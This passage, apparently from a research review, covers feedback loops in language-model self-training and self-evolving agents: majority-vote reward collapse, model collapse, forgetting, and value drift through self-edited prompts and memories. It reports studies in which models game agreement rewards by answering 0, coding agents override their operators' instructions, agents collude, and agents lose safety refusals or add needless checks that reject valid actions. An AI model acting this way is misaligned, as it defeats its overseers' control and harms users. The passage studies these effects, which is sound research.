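A language model can also be in a feedback loop without any users, if developers train it on its own text. Its past answers then change its parameters, so they influence every later conversation. Starting a new conversation, which removed the effect of GPT-4o's essays, can't undo this training.

### Majority votes as rewards

In majority-vote training, a model answers the same question several times. Each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

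Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the first with probability w. With an odd number m of votes, the chance that the first answer wins has a slope at w = 1/2 of

m × C(m − 1, (m − 1)/2) / 2^(m − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| Answers per vote | Chance that an answer with 60% of the probability wins | Slope at one half |
|---|---|---|
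| 3 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 15 | 79% | 3.1 |
| 63 | 95% | 6.4 |

All these slopes are above 1, so by the slope test an even split is unstable. Voting amplifies whichever answer leads, and larger votes amplify it more strongly.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how fast this happens. A round of training that fully optimises the reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model that began the round. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over four rounds. Real updates achieve only part of this increase, but He and colleagues proved that the probability still converges to 1 if the same answer stays in the majority. The penalty only slows this down, because each round measures it from the latest model instead of the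 original one.

Training a language model on its own answers can improve it a great deal. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without giving them the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on a 2024 school mathematics competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. After training, the model's single answers to the mathematics problems were more accurate on average than the original model's majority vote, so it had learned to do more than repeat the answers it already gave most often.

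### Why wrong votes can still help

At the start of training on the competition problems, the majority answer was correct only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 5 and the model's ten attempts are 7, 7, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The most common answer is 7, so both 7s wrongly earn a reward and the 5 wrongly earns none. The other seven answers are wrong and correctly earn nothing. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit", and it depends on the model's wrong answers varying from one attempt to the next.

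Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found a second reason. Training adds up the changes computed from many questions and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In a typical batch, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Mistaken votes therefore do little damage if they change the parameters in unrelated directions, because those changes largely cancel.

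To test this, they started with correct rewards and flipped some of them, either at random or by a shared rule that took rewards from the longest correct answers and gave them to the shortest wrong ones. They then estimated how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the update from the correct rewards. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, though sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

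| Rewards flipped, approximately | Match when flipped at random | Match when flipped by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The errors in majority votes on mathematics problems behaved like random flips, with a match of 0.997. Training could also correct wrong majority votes on problems it hadn't used. Of 66 hard problems that a model's majority vote initially got wrong, it got 13 right after 20 training steps.

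Rewards based on true answers still worked better than vote-based rewards over a whole training run. On a standard set of 500 problems, they raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while vote-based rewards raised it to 77.2%. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than independent errors would.

### How the training collapses

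If majority-vote training continues long enough, a model can learn to produce matching answers without solving the problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At first, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did in training that rewarded correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward for agreement jumped. By then the model was giving much the same final answer to every question.

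*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from step 846 of a similar run. The questions were how much sucrose a solution needed and what a wheel's top speed was. The model's working contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but its final answer to both questions was 0. Because all the attempts at each question gave the same answer, they all earned the full reward.

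If a reward measures only agreement among a model's answers, the model can get the maximum reward by always answering 0. It can learn to do this because it uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit it learns on one question spreads to others. He et al. tried many training settings with five kinds of reward based on the model's own agreement or confidence. Nearly all eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

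Stability also depended on the number of training problems. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but training on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise separate answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. In one run, the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of the 32 training problems, but the model still improved on other tests.

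Shafayat and colleagues also removed the feedback loop by taking the majority votes from the original model once and keeping those labels fixed throughout training. Training became much more stable and performed about as well as with constantly updated votes, which is good evidence that updating the votes contributes to the collapse. However, Wilson and colleagues found that although fixed labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, the model updates they produced contained far less of the correct update.

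### Votes about values

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can be wrong. Either the model usually gives the right answer but a small sample happens to produce a wrong majority, or the model usually gives the wrong answer.

| Answers per vote | Error if the model is right 60% of the time | Error if it is right 40% of the time |
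|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 63 | 5% | 95% |

More votes fix the first problem but make the second worse. The votes alone generally can't show which problem the model has, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. In mathematics, an outside check can show which it is. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how checking answers with a tool can stop a popular false answer from gaining votes in every round.

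Suppose instead that a language model schedules the clinic's operations, and it puts the urgent patient first in 60% of its attempts at a close case. Voting will help if there is a right answer and the model tends to find it. It may also remove careless slips from a model whose judgment is usually good. But no tool can check the verdict, and 15 votes from one model are samples from the same weights, not independent opinions about how much urgency should count, so the double-counting objection applies to them too.

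Training a model to give the same verdict every time would also remove useful information, because a 60–40 split in its verdicts may be a reasonable sign that the case is close.

Errors about values are also less likely to cancel out than errors in mathematics. One wrong answer in algebra and another in geometry may push the parameters in unrelated directions, but a model that overrates urgency makes a similar mistake in every contested case. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to do worse where many questions share an error, as with common misconceptions. An excessive value weight would be such an error, although their experiments used only mathematics.

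*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some direct evidence from safety behaviour. It found that majority-vote training made models refuse harmful requests more often if refusal was already their dominant response, and comply more often if compliance was.

### Whether copying strengthens a trait

Training a model to imitate its own text, without any vote, is much less likely to strengthen its tendencies. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism. They then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. In their imitation experiments, each round normally restarted from the original model, so the trait could be passed on only through the text.

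The traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments that used free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs strengthened a trait by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The increases were also sensitive to small changes. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew when the run began with 24 examples of the trait but faded almost to zero when it began with 26. When the researchers reran one of the growing cases ten times with different random numbers, none reproduced the growth.

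Plain copying is close to the neutral case f(w) = w, in which only chance changes the weight. Traits were steadier when each round used hundreds of examples instead of a few dozen, as the drift model predicts.

The learner's own bias can also move the weight in a consistent direction. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares self-training to a chain of people who each learn a language from the previous person. For learners that follow Bayes' rule, repeated learning strengthens whatever biases they start with. Suppose each new model behaves as if it had already seen ten cases, eight of which favoured urgency, and then learns from 90 verdicts by its predecessor. If the predecessor's share for urgency is w, the new model's expected share is

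(90w + 8)/100

The share starts at 0.5, rises to 0.53, then 0.557, and approaches 0.8. The chain converges on the bias regardless of the first model's verdicts. This could also explain why many of the traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments faded, since each round began with an original model without the trait.

Preference training gave a different result from imitation. Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. Superstitious optimism and a mystical tone grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the latest model, but this growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original. Imitation gives a model a fixed target to copy, whereas this preference training rewards it for being less like the original, so each round can push it further in the same direction.

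In the imitation experiments, stronger traits usually came with obvious damage, such as replies made almost entirely of emojis. The preference-trained models wrote shorter sentences but stayed fairly coherent, so a developer could miss the change in traits. The setup makes the strong assumption that users always prefer the newest model. This is more plausible for sycophancy, because people often like being agreed with.

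### Model collapse

A model trained on its own text can lose variety even if no single trait grows. Shumailov and colleagues brought this problem, known as model collapse, to wide attention in 2023 and 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that they distinguished an early stage, when rare kinds of text disappear, from a late stage, when the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

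Sampling alone can cause the early stage. Suppose one text in 1,000 defends an unusual moral view, and the model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them will defend that view. If the successor learns only from those texts, it may never produce the view again.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that performance kept getting worse when each round's synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but the collapse didn't occur when they kept the original data and added each round's synthetic text to it.

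The difference is like the one between a fixed step and an urn. Suppose a model copies the proportions in its training data perfectly except for sampling noise, and each round produces 100 texts that favour one of two values. If the new texts replace the old ones, the expected balance between the values is multiplied by 1 − 1/100 each round, so it halves about every 69 rounds. If the texts accumulate from an initial 100, the factor in round n is

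1 − 1/(100(n + 1)²)

and the total expected loss stays below 0.7%, however many rounds follow.

Researchers now disagree mainly about what counts as collapse and how much damage remains when real data are kept in training. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little text online, notes that the most catastrophic results often depend on the unrealistic assumption that synthetic data replace all real data. It warns that less severe losses would still most affect rare languages and marginalised viewpoints. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proved that collapse is unavoidable under full replacement in a simplified statistical model, but found a different outcome when even 1% of the data were real.

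However, *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the accumulation result that keeping the original data prevents runaway collapse, because a model can stop improving without getting worse every round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when the original data is kept, the final model can be worse than one trained only on real data.

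Average quality can also hide a change in how a model treats people. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on biographies it had written. They measured the gender gap in how reliably it identified people's occupations, and its score on a general knowledge test where guessing gives about 25%. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples.

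| Round | Gender gap, continued biographies | Knowledge score | Gender gap, new biographies | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

After one round of continued biographies, the gap widened but the knowledge score hardly moved. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of collapse appear. In later rounds with new biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting level, but the model's knowledge score fell to that of guessing. The small gap may therefore partly reflect the model becoming bad at identifying anyone's occupation.

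### Forgetting and replay

Later training on data from another source can also overwrite a model's earlier behaviour, which researchers call forgetting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) trained models on medical answers, some of them harmful, and then tested them on questions about self-interest. The table shows the percentage-point difference in how often Qwen3.5-9B gave aligned answers to those questions, compared with a copy trained on no harmful answers.

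| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning off | Change with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

Training on one subject changed the model's behaviour on another. Letting the model reason before it answered hid most of the change, so a developer who tested the model only with reasoning enabled could have missed it.

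Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, explain when new training damages old behaviour. If the model already performs as well as it can on old tasks, a small update of size η raises its error on them by about

(η²/2) gᵀHg

Here g is the direction in which the new task pushes the parameters, and H describes how sharply the old error rises in each direction. A small change to parameters that the old tasks depend on can do more damage than a large change to parameters they don't depend on.

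An agent can also forget without retraining, by rewriting its workflow, skills or memory. Yu and colleagues let agents revise a workflow for simple customer-service tasks so that it could handle complex ones, and required some of them to preserve the original workflow's main features. With GPT-5.1 making the revisions, agents with this requirement ended with 52.8% on the simple tasks and 33.4% on the complex ones, compared with 41.8% and 23.9% for agents without it. The unrestricted agents kept adding checks, which eventually rejected valid actions. These scores measure competence, so they don't show whether an agent's values would erode in the same way.

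Another common protection is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Suppose a model trains each round on 1,000 verdicts, and the original verdicts were evenly split between urgency and waiting time. If all 1,000 come from the previous model, the share favoring urgency eventually drifts to 0 or 1. If 1% are original verdicts, the share varies around one half with a standard deviation of about 0.11, which falls to about 0.03 if 10% are original.

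Replay pulls the model back towards its old behaviour whether or not that behaviour was good. It also protects only the behaviour that the old examples test. If any reasonable weight would give the same answer on all of those examples, the model can keep answering them correctly while its answers on close cases change.

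## Language-model agents that rewrite their own values and memories

An agent can also change its values without training, by editing text it reads before each task. The text may be a standing prompt that describes how the agent should behave, or a memory of its earlier work. These agents most resemble the clinic agent, because their past output feeds directly into their next decision.

### Six models that edited their own prompts

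Stroganov started each model with an empty standing prompt. The model drafted a new prompt, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, discarded it or declared that no further change was worthwhile. The model had no goal in a third of the runs, had to make itself happier in another third, and had to make itself better, by its own interpretation of "better", in the rest. Each of six models did three runs per condition, for a total of 54, and most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

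| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Average number of versions | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 18.0 | 4% |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop. Models stopped most often when they had no goal (15 of 18 runs) and least often when they were told to improve themselves (7 of 18), but the choice of model generally mattered more than the instruction.

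Stroganov calls it "convergence" when a model stops revising its values, but stopping means only that the values no longer change. In 6 of the 18 Claude runs, the model kept its first version, so its final values came from a single draft. Comparing separate runs of the same model can show whether such values arose by chance.

### How similar the final values were

Stroganov compared the kinds of value that the final prompts mentioned. The overlap between two prompts is the number of kinds that both mention divided by the number that at least one mentions. It averaged 0.59 for prompts written by the same model and 0.48 for prompts written by different models. The difference is small but statistically significant (p < 0.001).

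One reason for the overlap between models is that clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of all six, usually from the first version on. Other values appeared in some versions and not in others. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one core value (honesty, helpfulness, safety or acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version had mentioned. The Claude models lost such terms by shortening their prompts. One Sonnet run ended with eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Gemini-3 Pro and GPT-4o instead kept adding and removing terms.

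The values probably come from the models' training. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without letting them edit anything. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. This is consistent with trained dispositions having kept the values from drifting far, though a model's favourite vocabulary could produce the same match.

A few runs behaved differently. In one happiness run, Gemini-3 Pro gave itself a series of characters, including the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, and criticized the previous character each time it adopted a new one. The same characters returned every four or five versions, much as the weights of three values can cycle when each value beats another. In one of its three happiness runs, Grok-4 dropped the name "Grok" in the first version, and the final version also lacked it. The other two runs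 kept the name. This looks like an early chance change that persisted, but three runs are too few to establish lock-in.

### Whether the edits improved anything

Stroganov sampled changes from the runs that asked for a better version, to check whether they were real improvements. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. Then the same model, using the old prompt, judged the two answers without being told which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

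| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o replaced about 30% of the words in its prompt with each new version, but none of the 20 sampled changes made a difference to its answers that it could reliably detect. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, mainly because its prompts grew long and its answers grew wordy. Even the Claude models' success came mostly from the first version of their prompts, and the six comparisons involving later versions split evenly between better, worse and no difference.

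Stroganov searched 631 notes in which the models evaluated or justified changes and found none that considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to noise in their own tests. If each new version is exactly as good as the old one, a model that adopts whichever looks better in a single noisy comparison will adopt about ten new versions in 20 rounds. If a version had to win five comparisons in a row, the model would adopt only one in 32. Without a rule like this, random differences keep changing the prompt, just as random decisions keep moving the clinic agent's weight.

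Each combination of model and instruction had only three runs, so one different outcome would change its stopping rate by 33 percentage points. The developers' hidden instructions may also explain some of the differences between models. Most importantly, the comparison of values measured words in a prompt, not behavior. An agent can stop mentioning safety and still refuse dangerous requests because of its training, or keep mentioning safety while its behavior changes.

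### Coding agents that revised their assigned values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* measured performance instead of vocabulary. Its agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 working sessions. Except in the control groups, each agent had an instruction file with a short statement of values based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. Agents given the "openness" statement were told to prefer bold changes to safe ones, and those given "conservation" were told to reuse proven approaches. Two more statements covered the theory's other pair of opposites, self-enhancement and self-transcendence (roughly, personal success and concern for others). One control group had no values statement, and another had unrelated text of similar length.

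In the main experiment, the software restored the original values before every session. In a follow-up, agents could rewrite their values and carry the changes into the next session. The table shows average scores on a programming-contest problem, with ten runs per group.

| Starting values | Score with fixed values | Score with self-revised values | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | −14,685 |
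| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 | −11,346 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 | +2,155 |
| Unrelated text | 549,616 | 542,313 | −7,303 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 | −5,945 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | +25,307 |

Only the changes for openness and conservation were statistically significant. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from about 60,400 points to about 20,400. But openness still scored highest and conservation lowest, so the assigned values still mattered after 15 sessions.

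If the model's trained dispositions act as an anchor, agents that revise their values should drift back towards the model's behaviour without assigned values. The openness and conservation scores fit this well, as both groups lost about two thirds of their distance from the fixed no-values group. Openness went from 21,700 points above that group with fixed values to 7,000 above it after revision, and conservation went from 38,700 below to 13,400 below. The self-enhancement and unrelated-text groups moved slightly further away, but these changes could easily be noise.

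The narrowing has other possible causes. Chance explains a little of it, because the highest and lowest of six averages are usually extreme partly by luck and would tend to be less extreme in new runs. But chance can't explain most of the narrowing, since every run with fixed openness values beat every run with fixed conservation values.

The task itself may have made the agents more alike. They could see how their programs scored on practice cases, so agents with different values had a common reason to adopt whatever worked. A preliminary reading of the revised statements supports this, because most had become highly specific to the problem. The statements had also grown to several times their original length, which may have reduced the influence of the original values. That would move both extremes towards the middle without any anchor.

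Giving the revised statements to agents working on a different problem would help separate these explanations. Advice about one contest problem should have little effect there, but a general change in values should carry over. The researchers didn't test this. Similar scores also don't prove similar values, because a bold agent and a cautious one can do equally well in different ways.

### When trained values override an instruction

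Trained dispositions can also lead an agent away from what its operator wants. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* used code comments containing arguments against the agents' instructions. Each agent completed 12 tasks, with ten runs for each combination of model, instruction and comments.

One instruction told the agent to pass on users' data without removing their identities and said a legal agreement allowed this. Without comments arguing for privacy, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost never disobeyed. With them, Haiku 4.5 often disobeyed and GPT-5 mini almost always did. When the instruction instead protected privacy and the comments argued for more useful data, the comments hardly changed either model's behavior. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite pattern and gave up privacy under pressure from the comments.

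Disobedience often increased during a run. When GPT-5 mini was told to skip repeated security checks to save time, its disobedience rate rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth task. The tasks came in random order, so the later ones weren't harder. But by the later tasks the agent had seen both more comments and more of its own earlier code, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The comments also gave reasons, some of them serious, such as a warning from auditors. A change that follows from new reasons isn't drift in the strict sense, even if the operator didn't want it. The experiment is better evidence that a model's trained values anchor its behavior, and that they can do so more strongly than a written instruction. Whether this is good depends on which values the training produced.

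### Societies in which few individuals change

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found a similar pull in simulated conversations between people from different cultures. They gave about 1,200 agents the backgrounds and values of real respondents to the World Values Survey. The agents talked in pairs about topics such as the retirement age, averaging about six conversations each. After every conversation, the software added a summary to each agent's memory, including an estimate of how the discussion had affected the agent's values.

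The survey places people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to self-expression. Another language model judged where each agent stood. The next table uses the stricter of two scoring methods for the first two results.

| Model | Agents that expressed their assigned values at the start | Agents whose values changed later | Agents that ended up traditional and survival-oriented |
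|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

Only 10.3% of the agents had been assigned traditional and survival-oriented values. The share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%.

The mix of values could shift this much with so little individual change because individual drift is measured from the start of the simulation, while the shift in the mix is measured against the survey data. Suppose an agent assigned moderate values argues like a traditionalist from its first conversation onward. It doesn't count as drifting because it hasn't changed since the simulation began, but the society has one fewer moderate than the survey data would imply. Most of the distortion arose this way, before the agents had much history to learn from.

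The figures for later change are probably too low, because Atif and colleagues compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. For an agent with six conversations, the first two make up a third of the history, which would partly hide any change.

Another test suggests that the models are a source of the problem. When 82 agents received only a set of values, with no age, country or occupation, GPT-4o expressed the assigned values 71% of the time. But the largest movement in all three models was still towards traditional and survival-oriented values. The agents therefore partly converged on a position their model was biased towards, although feedback from their own conversations seems to have played a small part.

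### When agents learn from rewards

Several studies have found that agents stop following trained dispositions when their memory contains rewards for ignoring them. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested this with a habit of using a computing tool to solve mathematics problems. Agents lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. They earned 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers gave the agents rounds of easy problems, showing them their past choices and rewards, and then tested them on hard ones.

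Two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model, had extra training with DPO and GRPO to encourage tool use. The original model and GPT-4.1-mini served as comparisons.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
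| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The extra training didn't hold. The GRPO version started out using the tool more than the original model and ended up using it less.

The agents had learned a reasonable lesson from unrepresentative problems. If an agent can solve an easy problem either way, it earns 1.0 point without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, the tool is worth the lost points if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The agents couldn't learn from the easy rounds whether it does, just as a controller can't learn what it needs to know from data that vary too little.

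A second experiment was closer to lock-in. Groups of eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise, it shrank by 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept the capital they had. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the results.

Collusion spread over the three rounds when it needed only two or four agents to succeed, but declined, often almost to zero, when it needed six or eight. With a threshold of four, GRPO training against collusion lowered the initial rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate then climbed again. In one such group, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

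If each of eight agents colludes independently with probability 35.7%, four or more will collude about 31% of the time. Groups of identical agents could therefore develop opposite habits because of luck in the first round. Han and colleagues followed the groups for only three rounds, so we don't know how long those habits would have lasted.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, that handled 100 rounds of requests and kept a memory of them. Its safety stayed stable for 50 rounds. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it had adopted the flawed rule that refunds lead to high ratings. This one chance reward changed its later behaviour, as in lock-in, but showing that the outcome depended on that reward would require running many copies of the agent.

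The same team also gave seven leading models hand-written memories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. In one case, the memories described a medical agent succeeding by reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing, and the agent then did the same for someone with a gunshot wound. Across 40 cases, the models chose the harmful action 71.8% of the time on average, compared with 0% without memories. Telling them to treat the memories only as references reduced the rate to 51.4%.

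Unlike the clinic agent's records, these agents' records each include a result as well as a decision. The result was a rating or payment from outside, which gave the agent a reason to change, although a bad one. These experiments show what happens when agents learn from a poor measure of success, but they can't show that an agent's choices would change its values without any reward.

### When agents learn from ordinary work

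An agent that keeps memories of harmless work is a closer test, because nobody rewards it for doing anything unsafe. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spend three rounds fixing software problems and summarising the strategies it had used. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this work to 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

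When models trained themselves on tasks they had made up, safety scores also fell in every model the team tested. This kind of training changes a model's parameters, as majority-vote training does. In the runs the team tracked over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual, unlike the refund agent's sudden change.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at memory in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in simulated homes, and were then given harmful requests. In both settings, all seven models complied more often after gaining experience.

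A longer prompt could make a model less careful, whatever the prompt contains. To check this, the researchers replaced the memories with the same amount of text in the general instructions. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded in BrowserART, a safety test for agents that use a web browser.

| Model | Before | With memories of harmless work | With extra instructions of the same length |
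|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone had little effect. Zhao and colleagues then examined the cases in which an agent had switched from a safe response to an unsafe one. They attributed most of these switches to memories that described how to carry out a task, such as opening something and placing an object inside. Harmless tasks never call for a refusal, so the memories contained many examples of acting and none of refusing. Retrieving more of them at a time made the agents less safe.

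When the memories also included refusals of harmful tasks, the agents became safer but began to refuse some harmless requests. The direction of the change therefore depended on what the memories contained, as it does when the clinic agent logs its decisions unevenly.

This is drift in the strict sense, because knowing how to complete an ordinary household task is no reason to help with a dangerous one. It is also more systematic than the random drift of a weight with f(w) = w, since every model moved in the same direction. In the household tests, harmful compliance rose quickly and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level. In a longer experiment of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

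Even here, rewards may have contributed, because the software built each memory from a record of the agent's actions and feedback on their results. To isolate the effect of the agent's own choices, researchers could compare these memories with ones built from the same tasks without any information about success.

### Whether agents use what they remember

A stored memory can influence an agent only if the agent uses it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, tested whether agents use their memories. The researchers altered the memories of agents built on 13 models and four memory systems, then checked whether performance changed. Some memories were full records of earlier tasks, and others were short summaries of lessons.

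On most tasks, agents performed much worse when the researchers removed the full records or replaced them with irrelevant ones. Changing the summaries usually made little difference. In ReasoningBank, a system that provides only summaries, removing them lowered performance, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols often had almost no effect. Larger models performed better overall but ignored the content of summaries in much the same way.

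This complicates the safety results, because the comparison of prompt lengths also used ReasoningBank. Adding general instructions ruled out prompt length as the cause, but the cause could still be the presence of a section presented as lessons from experience. Repeating the safety tests with meaningless text in that section would show whether its presence alone is enough. The effect of adding refusals suggests that content matters for safety, and an agent might respond to a summary's general slant towards action even if it ignores the specific advice.

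The form of the log could therefore matter as much as its contents for an agent that retunes its values. A clinic agent that rereads full accounts of past cases might follow them closely, while one that reads a summary such as "urgency has usually come first" might behave as it did before.

### Restoring the original text

If memory carries values forward, resetting an agent's written values may not reset its behaviour. Tallam (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini in *Layered Mutability*. The agent's original description of itself called for careful reasoning that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam changed it to favour quick, decisive answers and let the agent build up memories from users who wanted speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

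Another model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style.

| Condition | Strength of the decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 |
| Edited description with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The edit raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the reset. The agent's behaviour also no longer matched its own description. The rating for that match fell from 7.0 to 3.6, so an inspector who read only the description would have been misled.

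The experiment was small, with five test tasks and one family of models. It also lacked an important comparison with an agent that met the same users but kept its original description throughout. The users' requests for speed might have produced the decisive style without any edit. In that case the agent would have been following those requests, and the 68% would be weak evidence about whether an earlier version of its values had survived in its memory.

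## Ways to keep the weights from running away

A single reset can leave old memories in place, so a more reliable protection acts at every update. The clinic's director can add an anchor to the fixed-step rule, so that each update also pulls the weight towards a reference weight, w*:

new weight = w + s(c − w) + k(w* − w)

The number k sets the strength of the pull. With k = 0.01, the pull closes 1% of the gap between the weight and the reference after each decision, whatever the decision was.

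### How strong the pull has to be

Suppose f(w) = w, so the agent's decisions don't move the weight on average and only the pull does. Let d be the gap w − w*. Then

new d = (1 − k)d + s(c − w)

The last term averages zero and has variance s²w(1 − w). Squaring both sides and averaging gives

new average of d² = (1 − k)² × (average of d²) + s² × (average of w(1 − w))

In the long run, the average of d² settles at some value V, which is the variance of the weight. The weight itself then averages w*, so w(1 − w) averages w*(1 − w*) − V. Substituting this and solving for V gives

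V = s²w*(1 − w*) / (2k − k² + s²)

The next table uses s = 0.05 and w* = 0.5.

| Pull k | Long-run standard deviation of the weight | Decisions until a gap halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | never |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 693 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 7 |

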